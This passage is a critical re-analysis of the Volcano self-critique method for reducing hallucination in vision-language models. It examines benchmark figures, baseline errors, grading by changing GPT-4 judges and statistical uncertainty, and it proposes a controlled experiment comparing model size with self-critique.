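Volcano's method lowered the rate by 8 points with the weaker starting model and 6 with the stronger one. Switching from the weaker model to the stronger one lowered it by 12 points without the method and 10 with it. So a better 7B starting model helped more than self-critique on this benchmark.

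The average score rose by 0.43 points for LLaVA-SFT+ but only 0.18 for LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-SFT+, the weaker model, had more errors to fix and more suitable training data, since it had generated the faulty answers in Volcano's training set. The training recipes also differ slightly, since Volcano's also included LLaVA-1.5's instruction data.

A later method casts doubt on Lee and colleagues' inference from the matched result that feedback in words works better than feedback as a number. *FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) also used LLaVA-RLHF's 7B starting model and trained it with numerical rewards, but gave separate rewards for invented objects, wrong attributes and wrong relations in each part of a sentence. The resulting model scored 3.09, with a hallucination rate of 0.36, and needs no second pass. With a single reward model instead of three, it scored 2.41, still above Volcano⁻.

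However, Jing and Du's grades may be too generous. In their table, MiniGPT-4 7B has the best MMHal-Bench result, with a hallucination rate of 24%. Yan and colleagues measured 83% for the same model on HQH, so the benchmarks would have to differ greatly for both figures to be right.

### Where the 24.9% comes from

Lee and colleagues' headline result is that Volcano improves on earlier methods for reducing hallucination by 24.9%. The figure matches the average of three percentage gains in MMHal-Bench score:

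| Comparison | Scores | Gain | Same starting model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LURE and Volcano 7B | 1.90 → 2.60 | 36.8% | No |
| Woodpecker and Volcano 7B | 1.98 → 2.60 | 31.3% | No |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B and Volcano⁻ 7B | 2.05 → 2.19 | 6.8% | Yes |

The average across the three comparisons is 24.99% (24.9% if truncated to one decimal place). The only matched comparison shows a gain of about 7%, and the other two raise the average.

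The hallucination rate fell by 16%, 9% and 13% in the same three comparisons, or 13% on average, so the 24.9% figure does not mean 24.9% fewer hallucinations.

### Self-critique and size at 7B and 13B

Lee and colleagues trained Volcano at two sizes, and LLaVA-1.5 comes in the same two. The four models form a two-by-two table in which one can compare the effects of size and self-critique directly. If L is the result for LLaVA-1.5 and V the result for Volcano, the average effects are

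$$\text{size} = \frac{(L_{13} - L_7) + (V_{13} - V_7)}{2} \qquad \text{self-critique} = \frac{(V_7 - L_7) + (V_{13} - L_{13})}{2}$$

"Self-critique" here means the whole method, including the extra training and the loop. Higher is better for every measure in the table except the hallucination rate.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | Volcano 7B | Volcano 13B | Effect of size | Effect of self-critique |
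|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.48 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| MMHal-Bench score | 2.42 | 2.54 | 2.60 | 2.64 | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| GAVIE average | 7.31 | 7.64 | 7.46 | 7.83 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| GAVIE accuracy | 6.42 | 6.80 | 6.52 | 6.94 | +0.40 | +0.12 |
| POPE accuracy (%) | 86.9 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| MM-Vet (%) | 31.2 | 36.1 | 32.0 | 38.0 | +5.5 | +1.4 |

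On MMHal-Bench, self-critique lowered the hallucination rate by 6 points at 7B and 4 at 13B, while the larger backbone lowered it by 3 points without self-critique and 1 with it. On GAVIE, size had about twice the effect of self-critique overall and more than three times the effect on the accuracy score, which measures hallucination. Most of Volcano's gain on GAVIE was in relevancy. Size also had the larger effect on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images.

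The effects of self-critique and backbone size overlap slightly on MMHal-Bench. Going from LLaVA-1.5 7B to Volcano 13B lowered the hallucination rate by 7 points, but the two effects measured separately add up to 9. That could mean self-critique helps a larger model less, although the difference is only two answers out of 96.

The gains by question type also changed with size. Volcano 7B improved most on questions about things that are not in the picture, but Volcano 13B scored 3 grade points lower than LLaVA-1.5 13B on those questions. The 13B version gained mainly on comparisons (9 points) and spatial relations (8 points), and it got worse at counting by 8 points, much as the 7B version had. Only the 7B results therefore support the idea that self-critique mainly helps a model withdraw invented objects.

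Volcano 7B and LLaVA-1.5 13B need roughly the same computation to run, so comparing them can help show whether extra computation is better used for self-critique or for a larger model. Volcano takes a little over twice as long as LLaVA-1.5 to answer, and a 13B model needs a little under twice as much computation per token as a 7B model. Volcano 7B did better on POPE and, by three answers, on MMHal-Bench, while LLaVA-1.5 13B did better on GAVIE and MM-Vet.

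### Two errors in the baselines

Lee and colleagues report two POPE accuracies for LLaVA-1.5 7B, 86.1% in their main results and 86.9% in their detailed results. The second is probably right, because it is the average of the model's scores on the random, popular and adversarial questions (88.2%, 87.3% and 85.2%). Volcano 7B scores 88.2% in both places, so its gain over LLaVA-1.5 is 1.3 points using the detailed figure, rather than 2.1. The 13B gain shrinks for the same reason. Except for Volcano, every model that appears in both sets of results has a lower accuracy in the main one.

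The reported scores on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general ability, have a similar problem. Lee and colleagues list an overall score of 59.9% for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 62.3% for Volcano 7B. LLaVA-1.5's score is the plain average of its scores in six categories, but the same average for Volcano is 58.4%, not 62.3%. By plain average, Volcano scores 1.5 points below LLaVA-1.5 at 7B and 1.5 points above it at 13B.

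### What improved on POPE

An increase in POPE accuracy can come from inventing fewer objects or from missing fewer. Lee and colleagues also report how often each model answered "yes", which is enough to tell these apart. Half of the questions are about objects that are present. If A is the accuracy and Y the share of "yes" answers, then

$$\text{present objects that get a "yes"} = A + Y - 0.5$$

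$$\text{absent objects that get a "yes"} = 0.5 + Y - A$$

The second quantity is the hallucination rate on POPE. Averaged over the three sets of questions, the results are:

| Model | Present objects that got a "yes" | Absent objects that got a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 79.5% | 5.7% |
| Volcano 7B | 83.4% | 7.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 79.1% | 5.1% |
| Volcano 13B | 83.5% | 6.9% |

Volcano was more accurate on POPE because it missed fewer of the objects in the picture, but at both model sizes it also reported slightly more objects that weren't there. The result shows that it recognised objects better, but it isn't evidence of less hallucination.

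### Other comparisons of size on MMHal-Bench

Model size seems to have a much larger effect on LLaVA-SFT+ than on LLaVA-1.5. The hallucination rate for LLaVA-SFT+ falls 12 points, from 0.67 at 7B to 0.55 at 13B, while the rate for LLaVA-1.5 falls 3 points. The rate for LLaVA-RLHF, which starts from LLaVA-SFT+, falls 11 points.

The 13B versions of both models also receive higher-resolution images, which reduced hallucination in Zhai and colleagues' tests, so some of the drop probably comes from the resolution. In other model families, the hallucination rate changed little with size. InstructBLIP had a rate of 0.58 at both 7B and 13B, and IDEFICS, an open model from 2023, went from 0.64 at 9B to 0.61 at 80B. LLaVA-SFT+ also hardly improved with size on the other two tests. Its GAVIE average rose from 7.06 to 7.09 and its POPE F1 from 82.7% to 82.8%.

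Jing and Du present their LLaVA results as evidence that model size is important, because POPE F1 rises from 66.4% at 7B to 77.1% at 13B. But their 7B figure comes from an early test by Li and colleagues, in which LLaVA answered "yes" 99% of the time. Sun and colleagues' own figure for LLaVA 7B is 76.0%. With that baseline, the gain from size is 1.1 points instead of 10.7.

### How uncertain a rate on 96 questions is

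The standard error of a hallucination rate p measured on n questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 0.50 on 96 questions, the standard error is 0.051, or about 5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either way. Volcano 7B's rate of 0.49 is therefore consistent with a true rate from 0.39 to 0.59, and nearly every system in the first table has a rate in that range.

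The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points if the two models answered separate sets of questions. With an error that large, chance could easily produce the 6-point gap between LLaVA-1.5 7B and Volcano 7B. Even the 12-point gap between the two sizes of LLaVA-SFT+ is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

All the models answered the same questions, though, so a paired test, such as the sign test described earlier, would be more informative. If Volcano fixed b answers and spoiled c, the standard error of the difference is

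$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Volcano 7B's net gain of six answers over LLaVA-1.5 7B has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points if it corrected six answers and made none worse, but 5.3 points if it corrected 16 and made 10 worse. The published rates are the same in both cases, so Lee and colleagues would need to release the grade for every answer to determine the standard error.

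On POPE's 9,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between two models is about half a point, so Volcano's gain of 1.3 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the questions are all about the same 500 images.

### Copied scores and changing judges

Many of the scores in Lee and colleagues' comparison come from an earlier paper by Sun and colleagues. The MMHal-Bench results for LLaVA-SFT+, LLaVA-RLHF, InstructBLIP, IDEFICS and Kosmos-2 are identical in both papers, including the grades for each of the eight question types.

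Copying also spreads mistakes. In Sun and colleagues' POPE results, InstructBLIP's figures for the popular questions are the same as MiniGPT-4's for the random questions, and the two models have identical figures for the adversarial questions. This looks like a copying error. Lee and colleagues list the same figures, as do Jing and Du.

MMHal-Bench scores reused from earlier papers may not be comparable with new ones, because the benchmark relies on GPT-4 for grading and OpenAI has updated GPT-4 several times. According to *SHIELD* (2025), the benchmark originally used gpt-4-0314, which is now deprecated. *SHIELD* used a newer version of GPT-4 to grade both LLaVA-1.5 7B and its new method, which keeps the comparison fair.

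The matched test of Volcano⁻ compares scores from separate rounds of grading, 2.19 for Volcano⁻ and 2.05 for LLaVA-RLHF. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the released LLaVA-RLHF models again. The 7B model scored 2.06, almost the same as before, although its hallucination rate fell from 0.68 to 0.64. The 13B model's score fell by 0.39, from 2.53 to 2.14, which is nearly three times Volcano⁻'s lead of 0.14.

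LLaVA-1.5's scores vary just as much from paper to paper. Lee and colleagues report a score of 2.42 and a hallucination rate of 0.55 for the 7B version. Lim and colleagues report 2.22 and 0.57 for the same version, and *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports 2.01 and 0.61. *See Different, Think Better* (2025) reports 1.93 and 0.70 for LLaVA-1.5. The 15-point difference between the lowest and highest hallucination rates, with no change in the method, is more than twice the improvement that Lee and colleagues measured for Volcano 7B. The judge is one likely cause, and the prompts and settings used to produce the answers may be another.

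Some papers still reuse old scores. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) lists LLaVA-RLHF at 2.53 and 0.57, the figures Sun and colleagues published for the 13B model in 2023. A stricter or more lenient version of GPT-4 would lower or raise a new method's score relative to these figures, even if the method hallucinated just as much.

### Later comparisons at two sizes

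In a 2026 paper, Zhao and colleagues compared Volcano's prompts, but not its trained model, with other methods on the same starting models. On AMBER, the prompts lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's CHAIR score from 8.6% to 8.2%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. In their tests of REVERSE, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues also used the same starting model for each method they compared, but they didn't vary backbone size within a model family.

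Lim and colleagues provide another two-by-two comparison, for a training method called AVES-DPO. LLaVA-1.5 describes an image, then two object detectors and two Qwen3-VL models, with 30 and 32 billion parameters, check the objects, attributes and relations in the description. LLaVA-1.5 rewrites the description to fix the errors and add missing details. If the checkers find new errors, it tries again, up to three times at 7B and five at 13B. Preference training then teaches LLaVA-1.5 to favour the final description over the original.

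| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | AVES-DPO 7B | AVES-DPO 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object | 51.4% | 50.4% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| AMBER hallucination rate | 32.5% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 17.6% |
| AMBER coverage | 50.5% | 51.3% | 40.8% | 40.4% |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Training lowered the share of captions with an invented object by 39 points at both sizes, while the larger backbone lowered it by only 1 point. Some of the reduction from training came from saying less, since AMBER coverage fell by about 10 points. On MMHal-Bench, training lowered the hallucination rate by 4 points at 7B but raised it by 4 at 13B, so the improvement in captions didn't reliably carry over to answering questions. Lim and colleagues class the feedback as the model's own, but much larger models found most kinds of error for it. The results therefore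 show the effect of training on corrections at two sizes, but are little evidence of how well LLaVA-1.5 can criticise itself.

AVES-DPO's training examples resemble the model's own writing. Lim and colleagues compared the average log probability per token that LLaVA-1.5 7B assigns to a corrected description and to the original description. The two were close when LLaVA-1.5 had written the correction, but the correction was much less probable when GPT-4V had written it. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned before preference training because of this same mismatch.

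Another method, from *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, trains LLaVA-1.5 on its own answers after a separate 7B classifier has checked them for hallucination. It reduced the model's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench by a relative 50.8% at 7B and 51.9% at 13B. He et al. trained on prompted self-corrections and also found similar gains at 7B and 13B, although they measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

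Some of these later tables introduce a new mismatch. Lim et al. and Yang et al. both list LLaVA-RLHF under LLaVA-1.5, but it started from LLaVA-SFT+. In Lim et al.'s figures, the AMBER hallucination rate is 32.5% for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 42.5% for LLaVA-RLHF 7B. That difference may reflect a weaker starting model rather than LLaVA-RLHF's training.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

Separating the effects requires training several sizes of one model with the same recipe, with and without critiques. The LLaVA recipe would suit this, because Zhai and colleagues have already used it with 7B, 13B and 33B backbones. All the models should have the same image encoder, resolution and instruction data. At each size, the experiment would need six versions:

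| Version | Extra training data | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Once |
| Reference answers | Volcano's questions with reference answers | Once |
| Several tries | Same as "Reference answers" | Writes several answers and chooses one |
| Critique-trained | Questions, reference answers, critiques and revisions | Once |
| Loop without critiques | Questions, reference answers and revisions | Revises and chooses, with no written critique |
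| Full loop | Same as "Critique-trained" | Critiques, revises and chooses |

Comparing "Reference answers" with the baseline measures the benefit of the extra images and answers. Comparing "Critique-trained" with "Reference answers" tests whether learning to critique improves the first answer. The gain from "Critique-trained" to "Full loop" is the effect of correcting the answer. Comparing "Full loop" with the version without critiques would show how much of that gain depends on writing down what is wrong. Lee and colleagues measured only some of these differences, and only with a 7B backbone.

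Comparing the full loop with "several tries" guards against crediting critiques with a gain that comes from extra computation. Both should have the same computing budget per question, counting the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. For a fair comparison across sizes, a 7B model should get nearly twice as many tokens as a 13B model.

The source of the faulty answers in the training data could also affect the comparison. If one model writes them all, as in Volcano's case, that model has the advantage of training on its own mistakes. If each model writes its own, the larger models have fewer and subtler errors to train on. Running the experiment both ways would show whether the source matters.

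To find out whether the benefit changes with size, one would subtract the gain at 7B from the gain at 13B. With F for the full loop and S for several tries, this is

$$(F_{13} - S_{13}) - (F_7 - S_7)$$

MMHal-Bench has too few questions to measure reliably the effect of self-critique or how that effect changes with backbone size. Suppose one in five answers switches between hallucinated and correct, in either direction, when two versions are compared. A paired test would then need about 440 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference, and about 1,700 for a 3-point difference. Detecting a 2-point change in the benefit of self-critique between two backbone sizes would take nearly 8,000.

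The measures should include coverage. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) scores each description for both errors and coverage, and uses a separate test of reasoning, science and mathematics to detect any loss of general ability. If a language model grades the answers, the researchers should use one fixed version for all of them, hide which system wrote each answer, and publish every grade.

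Results can also vary between training runs, so each model should be trained at least three times. The six versions need four training sets, and training both the 7B and 13B models three times on each set makes 24 runs. At Volcano's training speed, these runs would take about 540 hours, or a little over three weeks, on eight A100 processors.
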